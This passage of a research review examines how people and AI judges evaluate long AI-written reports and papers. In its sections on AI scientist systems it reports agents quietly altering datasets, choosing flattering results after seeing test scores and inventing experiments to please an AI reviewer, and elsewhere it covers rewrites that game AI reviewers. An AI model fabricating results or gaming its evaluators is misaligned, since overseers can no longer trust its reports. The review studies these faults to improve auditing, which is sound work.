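Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, however, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. The false positive rate, which is a different measure, was higher with one-sided explanations (58.0%) than with the answer alone (54.2%).

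These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Each false positive rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the 95% interval for a difference between two groups is roughly 14 points either way, even if every judgment is independent. The people who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the seven-point difference from the answer-only group could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people accept more right answers when they see a reasoning trace is somewhat stronger, with a gain of 15 points.

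Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem were in a similar position to people supervising AI systems on work they couldn't do themselves. Their accuracy on these problems was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with arguments on both sides and 58.9% with the reasoning trace. Here too, arguments on both sides didn't clearly do better than the trace.

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and when they didn't, they accepted it 36% of the time. Calculating from the accuracy figures, about 55% of the answers were right in the first case and 44% in the second. The likelihood ratio of a helpful trace was therefore only about 1.2, far too low to justify the difference in acceptance. However, participants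 gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

### Confident wording and apparent completeness

How people rate AI answers matters outside experiments too, because developers use such ratings to train models. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what these ratings measure in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models that are now several years old. They instructed the models to write some answers assertively and others cautiously, and to use complex language in some and simple language in others. The raters didn't see these instructions. One group marked errors in the answers and another scored their overall quality.

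Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The raters had missed many of the factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Answers in complex language contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' count, but the raters' error estimates hardly changed with complexity, so people can also miss a useful cue.

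Across all the answers, rated assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run either way, since raters may find assertive answers better or think that good answers sound assertive. A separate test suggests that overall impressions affect judgments of specific qualities. The researchers showed raters some answers to a different question, and the raters reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer false or self-contradictory.

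In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics judged four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds, and two colleagues analysed their scores and comments. The evaluators had similar difficulty keeping criteria apart, for example confusing whether an answer was correct with how much detail it gave. Oliveira and colleagues report that the evaluators rewarded length, the number of references and apparent completeness, often without establishing whether the references were relevant or reliable. One evaluator criticised an answer as too brief although the analysts considered it clear and complete.

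In the third round, the researchers asked about things that didn't exist, such as changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported a problem.

This study can't show how common such mistakes are or what causes them. It had only three evaluators, all from the research team, and the analysts had to interpret their comments. Longer answers may also have been more useful in some cases. The study's main value is that its answers were longer than those in the controlled experiments, ranging from 386 to 1,551 words for a question about bus passengers' rights.

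### Separating coherence from length, confidence and detail

None of these experiments changed only how well the parts of a text fit together. Some just compared answers with and without an explanation, and adding an explanation also changes how long, detailed and confident an answer seems. The table lists what the researchers varied and what else could explain their results.

| Experiment | Length of the text | What the researchers varied | What else could explain the result |
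|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Median of 9 to 115 words | Length and stated confidence | Longer versions gave more reasons and detail |
| Kim and colleagues, explanations | Up to 180 words | Whether there was an explanation | Length, detail and reasons |
| Kim and colleagues, contradictions | Up to 180 words | Nothing, as the contradictions arose by chance | Different questions, and facts that gave away the answer |
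| Palod and colleagues | Requested limit of 250 words for each explanation, summary or side, with no such limit for traces | Type of explanation | Length, content and tone |
| Hosking and colleagues | A single answer | Assertiveness and complexity | Length and number of claims |

The best-supported finding is that longer explanations and confident wording make people more willing to accept an answer. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately varied both and found the same pattern with three models. Coherence may partly explain the effect of length, because a longer explanation has more parts that can support one another. But readers may also take length as a sign of effort, or find more reasons to believe the answer in a longer explanation.

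Palod and colleagues' results for reasoning traces make it harder to attribute the effects of explanations to their coherence. DeepSeek R1's traces contain repetition, doubts and repeated checks, and people called them helpful less often than any other kind of explanation. Yet people who read them accepted more correct answers than any other group. A trace contains more of the working than a polished explanation, so it may give readers more to check, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

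The texts were also very short. A forty-page report of 16,000 words is almost 90 times the maximum length of Kim and colleagues' explanations. Participants could read a whole explanation in about a minute and keep most of it in mind. They didn't have to compare a summary with a table thirty pages later, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about global coherence in long work. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to longer, open-ended questions.

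The effects could be larger or smaller in a long report. As in the trivia experiments, the participants may have known and cared less than a professional reviewer would. But a long report has more room for supporting detail, and its contradictions are harder to find.

A better test would give reviewers several versions of the same reports, some with the right central finding and some with a wrong one. The versions would have the same length, tone and number of supporting facts, and would otherwise differ only in whether their chapters contradicted each other. The contradictions shouldn't reveal the right answer. Comparing how often reviewers accepted right and wrong reports would show whether coherence changed how well they told right from wrong, or only how readily they accepted reports in general.

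Such a test would need many more judgments than these experiments collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80% in the acceptance of wrong reports, researchers would need about 1,100 independent judgments of wrong reports in each condition. Palod and colleagues had about 100. If each report took an hour to review, two conditions would require about 2,200 hours for the wrong reports alone, which may be one reason researchers have mostly used short answers.

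## What a finished report or paper does not show

Some faults, such as the double counting in the staffing example, leave no trace in a finished document, so even a perfect reader couldn't find them there.

Researchers have studied such faults in papers by AI scientist systems. These systems use language models to generate an idea, write code, run experiments and write up the results, with little or no human help. They can keep their code and logs, which lets researchers compare the claims in a paper with what the system did.

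### Faults that leave a paper consistent

Leaving out failed attempts can make a result misleading without making anything in the paper false. Suppose a system builds 20 versions of a method and tests each on 200 questions, and every version would get 70% right in the long run. If luck affects each version separately, the scores will have a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 76% on average. A paper about that version alone would report its actual test score and contain no contradiction, but the version's long-run accuracy would be about six points lower than that score. Readers could correct for this only if they knew about the other 19 versions.

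The same can happen with whole projects. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that three of the four research ideas given to AI agents failed and the fourth became a published paper. Someone who saw only the published paper might have thought the agents much more reliable than they were.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four methodological faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, which was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

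| Fault | What it means | What Luo and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | Testing a method on datasets that are too easy | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets listed. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy ones when it could see earlier methods' scores |
| Data leakage | Letting test data influence training | No clear cases, but both systems sometimes replaced or cut down the data without saying so |
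| Metric misuse | Reporting whichever measure looks best | No sign of deliberate misuse, but arbitrary choices and substitutions |
| Post-hoc selection bias | Using test results to choose which experiment to report | Both systems did this |

Luo and colleagues tested AI systems for post-hoc selection, which here means using test scores to choose which version of a project to report. They gave each system five versions, ranked by their results on the training and validation data, which researchers may use to choose between versions. They then swapped the test scores so that the lowest-ranked version had the best test score. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked version 78.5% of the time before the swap and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked version before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward.

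An undisclosed change of data can produce an impressive result. In their data leakage test, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had used a subset of the data or made up its own dataset, and the papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its runs, and neither paper disclosed it. Those runs scored 66% and 71%, which wouldn't have made a reader suspicious.

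### Experiments that never took place

An AI system can also describe an experiment that it never ran. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) report in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* that their own system did this. The system takes a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. They gave it three published papers, had it write six new papers from each, and picked the best-looking paper from each set of six. When they checked these three against the code and results, they found that at least two described extra experiments that the system hadn't run, although its instructions forbade this. The invented experiments were in side analyses, where readers are less likely to notice a problem than in the main results.

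Feedback could make this worse. During development, an AI reviewer sometimes criticized a draft for having too few ablation studies, experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. The writing agent often responded by inventing some, and the review score went up. The agent needed both an instruction not to invent results and a clear, detailed summary of the real ones, and even then it sometimes made things up.

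For one of the starting papers, an AI reviewer gave a score of 6 to the version Miyai and colleagues picked, and 6.25 and 6.50 to two versions they rejected. They found more false numbers and claims in the two higher-scoring versions. The sample is too small to show how often scores are misleading, and the researchers were checking their own system. But developers have little reason to exaggerate how much their system makes up, so the examples are good evidence that the problem occurs.

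An outside test of an earlier system, the first AI Scientist, found similar errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Beel and colleagues found that five of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors, and that four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

### Auditing with and without the logs

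Luo and colleagues also tested how much the logs and code help an auditor. For each of the four faults, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Benchmark selection and post-hoc selection bias occurred naturally, but data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent, so the researchers added those two by hand. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions for recognising each fault. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

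The term "false positive" can be confusing here. Luo and colleagues use it for a clean project that the auditor flags as faulty, which is labeled a false alarm in the table. The opposite mistake, when a reviewer accepts a faulty project, is labeled a miss.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Misses, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
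| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 13% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 17% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 24% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% | 33% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 22% | 30% |

When given only the paper, the auditor did no better than guessing. It flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the clean ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. With the logs and code, d′ rose to about 1.3.

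Suppose 30% of projects have a particular fault. If a project passes an audit of the paper alone, the chance that it is free of the fault rises from 70% to about 71%. If the auditor also has the logs and code, a pass raises the chance to about 88%.

The comparison partly reflects how Luo and colleagues made their test cases. To add data leakage, they changed the code and altered the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, no auditor could have found the leak there, so an accuracy near 50% was inevitable. The two faults that occurred naturally provide a fairer test. Average accuracy on them was 55.5% from the paper alone and about 71% with the logs and code, still a large improvement.

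The newest version of the study, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. It gives an accuracy of 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with logs and code, the figures that Liu and colleagues cite. It also adds a fifth fault, dataset fabrication, which covers undisclosed changes to the data such as those in the leakage test.

The fifth fault can't account for the whole rise from 74.0% to 81.5%. If the results for the other four had stayed the same and each fault counted equally, even a perfect score on the fifth would have raised the average only to 79.2%. The cases, instructions or auditing model must also have changed, so the two sets of figures don't measure progress in auditing. False alarms seem less common in the new version, whose overall scores imply a rate of roughly 15% to 20%, down from 30%.

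### Expert reviews of papers by FARS

In a larger study, *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), human experts had the code and logs. FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma, wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Fifty-five volunteers with peer-review experience wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw results.

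The reviewers rated papers from 0 to 10 in steps of two, where 6 meant good enough to accept. The average rating was 3.17. About 18% of the reviews gave a 6, and none gave more. On separate scales from 1 to 4, presentation averaged 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00, so the reviewers thought the papers were better presented than researched.

Presentation also had the weakest correlation with the overall rating, at 0.45, compared with 0.65 for soundness and 0.74 for contribution. These experts don't seem to have judged the papers mainly on presentation, though they had been told to check the evidence.

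The reviewers formally recorded integrity problems in 47 reviews, affecting 39 of the 140 papers. Many more reviews mentioned a possible problem without recording a violation. The table shows the most relevant types of problem.

| Problem | Reviews that mentioned it | Of these, reviews that also recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, including hidden unfavourable runs | 64 | 22 |
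| Contradictions, such as different numbers in the abstract and a table | 37 | 19 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |

A careful reader could have found the contradictions without the logs, so checking a text for consistency still catches some bad work. But a reader usually needs the raw results to tell that a number was fabricated. Tang and colleagues argue that reviewers who saw only the text would miss such errors. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of reviewers without the code and logs.

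Reviewers recorded integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0 and in 2.0% of those that gave a 6. They knew about the problems when they chose their ratings, and may have given low ratings because of them. The figures therefore don't establish that fabrication mostly occurs in obviously weak papers, or show how someone who had only the text would have rated the same papers.

Some features of the study call for caution. Volunteers chose which papers to review, and two of the named reviewers co-authored the study. Reviewers reported using a language model in about three quarters of the reviews, mostly to polish and summarise.

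Tang and colleagues also ran the papers through an AI reviewer. Its scores averaged 5.00, compared with 3.23 for the human ratings averaged by paper. But it gave only 1.8% of papers a 6 or more, the range that counts as acceptance, while 11.4% reached that level with the human reviewers.

### Whether logs solve the problem

Logs are long and may be incomplete, and someone has to review them too. FARS used about 130 million tokens (words or parts of words) for each paper. Much of this was probably text the agents read more than once, but if even 1% of it ended up in the logs, a person would need 50 to 100 hours to read them at the pace Bowman and colleagues assume for careful reading.

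Luo and colleagues reply that AI auditors can read the logs. Their results partly support this, but at the false-alarm rates in the 2025 version, an auditor that checks a clean project for all four faults has about a 77% chance of raising at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. A person would then have to investigate most of the clean projects. The auditor may work better for deciding where a person should look first.

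A person can also check a sample. Suppose 20 of a report's 200 claims are invented, and a reviewer picks ten at random and looks for the run or record behind each. The chance of finding at least one invented claim is about 66%. If only two are invented, the chance falls to about 10%, so the reviewer should start with the claims that matter most to the conclusion. To find discarded results, the reviewer has to pick runs from the log instead and check whether the report accounts for them.

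Incomplete logs are a harder problem. When Luo and colleagues added data leakage, they made sure the logs recorded it, so their test measures how well an auditor does when the logs record the fault. They acknowledge that their method may fail when the logs and code don't reflect a fault. An agent that writes its own log could leave out a run or describe it wrongly. A log is more trustworthy if the software that runs the experiments records each one automatically, before anyone knows which results will support the conclusion. Such a log also differs from the reasoning traces that Palod and colleagues showed to students, which are more of the model's own writing.

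Readers can miss a mistake even when they have the complete record. In one of Miyai and colleagues' projects, the system had to tell familiar types of image from unfamiliar ones. It wrote code that adjusted the scores within each batch of images. Each batch was either all familiar or all unfamiliar, so the adjustment revealed the answer and the method seemed to improve. The code was available to read, but Miyai and colleagues say that spotting the mistake takes knowledge of the field.

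It isn't clear that AI help makes people better at this kind of checking. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) compared teams that assessed whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but not better than teams working without AI.

These objections limit what logs can do, but they don't make the paper alone a better basis for judgment. The AI systems in Luo and colleagues' experiments are old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes or catch more of them, but even a better auditor couldn't find a discarded run in a paper that contains no sign of it.

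### Research ideas before and after testing

The strongest evidence about a proposal comes from carrying it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up earlier research in which experts rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea written by a person or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

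The ratings of the AI ideas fell more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the AI ideas lost their initial lead. The chemistry review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes the results of the AI ideas as less attractive than those of the human ones. Both groups of ideas were judged first as proposals and then as papers, so the change of document alone doesn't explain why the AI ideas lost more. The first reviewers evidently responded to something in the AI proposals that didn't predict how well the projects would turn out.

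### Polished writing as a sign of quality

Reviewers without logs or expert knowledge may fall back on the quality of the writing. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025) found that this is a less reliable guide than it used to be. In the study, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues dated each scientist's adoption of language models from the first manuscript with statistical signs of AI help, then compared adopters with similar scientists who hadn't adopted them.

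In the preprint of their study, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) report analysing 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer review reports. Scientists who adopted language models produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. AI-assisted papers also tended to use more complex language.

Kusumegi and colleagues used later publication in a peer-reviewed outlet as one measure of quality. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex language were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex language were less likely to be. As AI-assisted papers become more common, complex language will become a less useful cue for an editor who can't tell the two groups apart.

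This doesn't prove that language models make research worse. Scientists with weaker results may rely on them more, or use them to make a weak paper sound impressive. Either way, the cue is no longer useful to reviewers.

Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality because it depends on other reviewers. If they have learned to distrust prose that sounds like AI, they may reject complex AI-assisted papers whose research is sound. Complexity also differs from coherence, so the study is direct evidence that one feature of good writing, complexity, no longer indicates quality as it once did, but only indirect evidence about coherence.

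In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), Mathijs de Vaan, a co-author of the study, says the next step is to see whether language models can help pick out the more rigorous articles.

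## How AI judges respond to the way long work is written

An AI judge may be swayed by how a forty-page report is written, even though it can read the report much faster than a person and doesn't get tired. Researchers have tested this by rewriting papers, padding answers and planting errors, then seeing how the judges respond.

### How an AI judge is set up

In one common set-up, an AI judge receives a document and written instructions, often including a rubric that lists the qualities to assess and gives a scale for each. The judge replies with scores and sometimes a written review. In the other, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Choosing between two answers is simpler than scoring each, but the choice can't show that both are wrong.

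Many AI judges see only the finished text. Others can run code or look up the papers a document cites, which affects the kinds of errors they can catch.

### The same papers with different framing

Li, Wang and colleagues reported the largest of these experiments in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (August 2026). They had two language models rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Human reviewers had rated the papers from very weak to very strong. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and 4,080 rewritten versions, without being told how any version had been changed.

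The main results come from 2,880 of these rewrites, each changing one feature of the writing in one of two directions. The table shows how far the overall score moved from the original's, averaged over reviewers, rewriting models and two sets of instructions. Scores go up to 10, and a 6 means the paper is acceptable.

| Feature | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | Change, positive | Change, negative | Gap |
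|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | More emphasis on reported comparisons | Less emphasis on advantages over other methods | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance | More assertive claims | More cautious claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope | Broader framing | Framing tied to the settings tested | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | Clearly signposted | Woven into the narrative | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
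| Technical register | More formal | Plainer | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | Simpler | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

A half-point difference in score can decide whether a paper passes. The share of reviews giving a 6 or more was 13 percentage points higher for the positive evidence versions than for the negative ones. The difference was 12 percentage points for novelty and 9 for scope.

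Changes to vocabulary and syntax, the feature closest to fluency, had almost no effect on average. The AI reviewers responded much more to how strongly a paper presented its evidence and claims. None of the six changes made a paper's parts contradict one another, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of coherence. Signposting is the feature closest to coherence, and its effect was small.

Assertive writing could be a useful cue in ordinary submissions if researchers with stronger results write more confidently. But this experiment used both an assertive and a cautious version of every paper. If the rewriting preserved the content, assertiveness was no evidence of a paper's quality, and both versions should have received the same score.

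The AI reviewers also gave separate scores for soundness, contribution and presentation. Two features of the wording, evidence framing and novelty stance, had larger effects on the soundness and contribution scores than on the presentation score, so ignoring the presentation score would not remove the influence of the wording.

Part of the reviewers' response may be to changes in content rather than wording. Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to keep the methods, reported values and meaning, but allowed them to change captions, tables and the presentation of results. The automatic checks covered features such as citations, labels and code, but not the meaning of each claim, so a cautious rewrite could have dropped a valid claim or an assertive one could have overstated a result.

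The reviewers also disagreed about whether a rewrite improved on the original. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the text and the reviewers had standard instructions, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored the version with positive evidence framing 0.36 higher than the original and the version with negative framing 0.10 lower. Claude Sonnet 5 scored both versions lower than the original, by 0.31 and 0.44. Both reviewers scored the positive version higher than the negative one, but only Qwen scored it higher than the original. Comparing the two versions with each other measures the effect of framing better than comparing them with the original, because a language model rewrote both.

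Low scores tended to rise and high scores tended to fall. With positive evidence framing and standard instructions, papers that had scored 1 to 3 gained 1.05 points on average, while those that had scored 8 to 10 lost 0.19. Part of this pattern could be due to chance, because most versions got only one review from each AI reviewer under each set of instructions. Some very low or high scores were probably flukes, and a second review would have been closer to average whatever the wording.

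The same features mattered most for papers that human reviewers had rated low and high, and better papers weren't consistently more resistant to framing. If framing raises the scores of good and bad papers equally, the judge becomes more likely to accept papers but can still tell them apart equally well. When only some authors frame their work assertively, the ranking becomes less accurate, and a cautious author can lose a place to someone with weaker results.

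Nobody gave the rewritten papers to human reviewers, so the experiment can't show whether people are more or less sensitive to framing than AI judges.

### What stricter instructions changed

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of style with a second set of instructions. They told the reviewers to require concrete evidence for a high rating and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

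The average score of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, but the order of the papers stayed much the same. The rank correlation between scores under the two sets of instructions was 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order).

The stricter instructions didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to framing. The average effect of all the rewrites hardly changed, but positive and negative effects cancel out in that average. The gap between the positive and negative versions, calculated from their separate figures, grew from 0.46 to 0.72 for evidence framing and from 0.47 to 0.61 for novelty. The experiment's largest gain from positive evidence framing, 0.93 points, also came under the strict instructions. Perhaps a judge that has to find concrete evidence gives more credit to a paper that makes its evidence prominent. But for Qwen 3.5 Flash, the evidence gap in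 GPT-5.5's rewrites shrank from 0.46 to 0.35.

The original papers also had scores from ICLR's human reviewers, so the AI and human ratings can be compared on roughly the same task. With standard instructions, all five AI reviewers gave higher scores than the humans did, by an average of 0.42 to 2.93 points. Strict instructions cut the gap between Qwen's average and the human average from 2.09 points to 0.02. But the correlation between its ranking of the papers and the human ranking fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.40, so Qwen hadn't become better at picking the papers that people preferred. The correlation rose somewhat for three of the other four reviewers.

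These correlations would be below 1 even if the AI reviewers were excellent, because human reviewers disagree and their average score isn't a perfect measure of a paper's merit.

### Errors planted in papers

Planting errors in papers gives researchers a firmer standard for judging reviewers, because they know what a reviewer should find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers, then ran the papers through general-purpose language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30.

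All the systems together caught 93, so they often missed different errors. Running the same model three times didn't uncover more errors.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. The systems, like human readers, had trouble noticing omissions, and no AI reviewer asked about the missing statements.

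The score of 71 depends heavily on how hard the errors were to find. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, and deleting text was one way of making the test harder. Litvak spot-checked the errors instead of verifying all 100 by hand, and a language model was used to match review comments to planted errors.

Human reviewers in the *BMJ* trials found about a third or fewer of the major errors planted in papers. This doesn't show that AI reviewers are better, because they were tested on different papers with different errors.

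Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which are comments about errors that don't exist. This matters because a system can catch more errors just by making more comments. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 caught 66 planted errors but made 704 comments on the ten papers, about 70 per paper for an author to work through. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 203 comments and caught 42. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error were probably right, because published papers contain mistakes that nobody planted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers and counted an average of 4.66 mistakes in each.

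Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did check for false alarms by having the AI reviewers read unaltered papers as well as copies with planted errors. They planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle slips to blatant contradictions and included false descriptions of a cited paper's findings. The table gives the share of planted errors that each system caught, for some of the 12 systems tested.

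| Reviewer | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, citation errors | Machine learning, all errors | Machine learning, citation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 60.5% | 22.2% | 63.9% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 18.2% | 81.1% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence instruction | 28.8% | 8.9% | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 26.7% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
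| Skepthical | 70.6% | 46.7% | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |

OpenReviewer-8B is a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, and it caught almost nothing, even in machine learning, its own field. It may have learned to write like a reviewer without learning to check a paper.

Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, caught more than twice as many errors when its instructions spelled out what to check. In the astrophysics runs with detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to test the papers' numbers and equations. When asked only to write a referee report, it had the same tools but just read each paper and replied. Li and colleagues' instructions to be strict, by contrast, mainly lowered scores. The two experiments measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

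In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest to catch. A false description of another paper can fit the text around it, so the reviewer needs to know the cited paper or look it up. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, always retrieves the cited papers, and it caught 46.7% of these errors. Claude Code could also have retrieved the papers but never did. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the other models had already learned much of the literature.

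Zubeldia and colleagues measured what share of each reviewer's objections to the unaltered copies were clearly false. For most systems, it was below 10%. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems.

These figures may be too favourable. The researchers counted only clear-cut objections, and panels of language models decided whether many of them were right. A person checked the scoring of planted errors for only one paper, and nobody checked the scoring of false alarms. The papers were at most 20 pages long, half the length of the staffing report.

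### Longer answers and tidier formatting

Researchers have long suspected AI judges of favouring longer answers. One measure of this length bias, from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), compares a judge's accuracy on two kinds of pair:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter, a length bias of 20 points. If the better answer is longer in 70% of pairs, the judge is right 74% of the time overall. If it is longer in only 30% of pairs, the judge is right 66% of the time. A test in which the better answer is usually longer will therefore make the judge look more accurate than it is.

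The same study found a similar problem when AI models judged answers to questions about images. The judges favoured the more informative answer, even when it was wrong. In the original data, this preference misled them in only about a third of pairs, and their accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. The answers weren't long documents, but the results show that a judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on a cue that happens to work in the test.

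Two recent studies of length bias seem to disagree, although they tested some of the same models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice for any of 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that some judges strongly preferred longer answers. Soumik calculated this preference as the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, and measured preference for formatting the same way.

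| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer answers (Soumik) | Preference for formatted answers (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so a judge could like padding and still show no correlation if the longer answers had other faults. They also used only one set of judging instructions, and others might produce a different result. Soumik tested padding more directly by comparing answers with versions expanded to about 2.8 times their length, for which an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. However, the test used only 50 pairs, so the figures for individual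 judges are rough.

The judges weren't simply choosing the longer text. When Soumik cut off part of an answer, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. They could recognise missing material when they had the full answer for comparison, but Litvak's AI reviewers had only the edited paper.

For most of Soumik's judges, formatting mattered more than length. Four of the five strongly preferred content with features such as headings and bullet points to the same content without them. Two people judged 30 of the same pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the people and the AI judges had the same task, and the difference is large for the most extreme judges.

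A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated their choices, yet both often favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. Asking such a judge again would make its verdict look more reliable without making it more likely to be right.

### What people and AI judges prefer in long answers

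Knowing which answers people prefer helps in deciding whether to fault AI judges for preferring well-written ones. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human choices between two long answers to a question. Many came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers counted an answer as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier one.

They scored about 5,000 of these pairs on nine qualities, and used most of them to fit a simple formula for predicting which answer people preferred:

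P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = Σ wᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ), plus a constant

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two answers' scores on quality i, and wᵢ is the weight of that quality. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Factuality had a weight of 0.05. In this model, one extra point for coherence multiplies the odds that people prefer an answer by about 1.8, while one extra point for factuality multiplies them by 1.05.

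This result suggests that people care more about coherence than truth, but the scores behind it are imperfect. A language model scored coherence, and its scores may partly reflect a general impression of quality, as human ratings of specific qualities often do. An automated tool scored factuality, and errors in its scores would tend to shrink factuality's weight. Relevance had a weight of −0.31, probably because it overlaps with coherence and completeness, not because people prefer irrelevant answers. That overlap makes the separate weights hard to interpret. The voters may also have known too little to spot factual errors.

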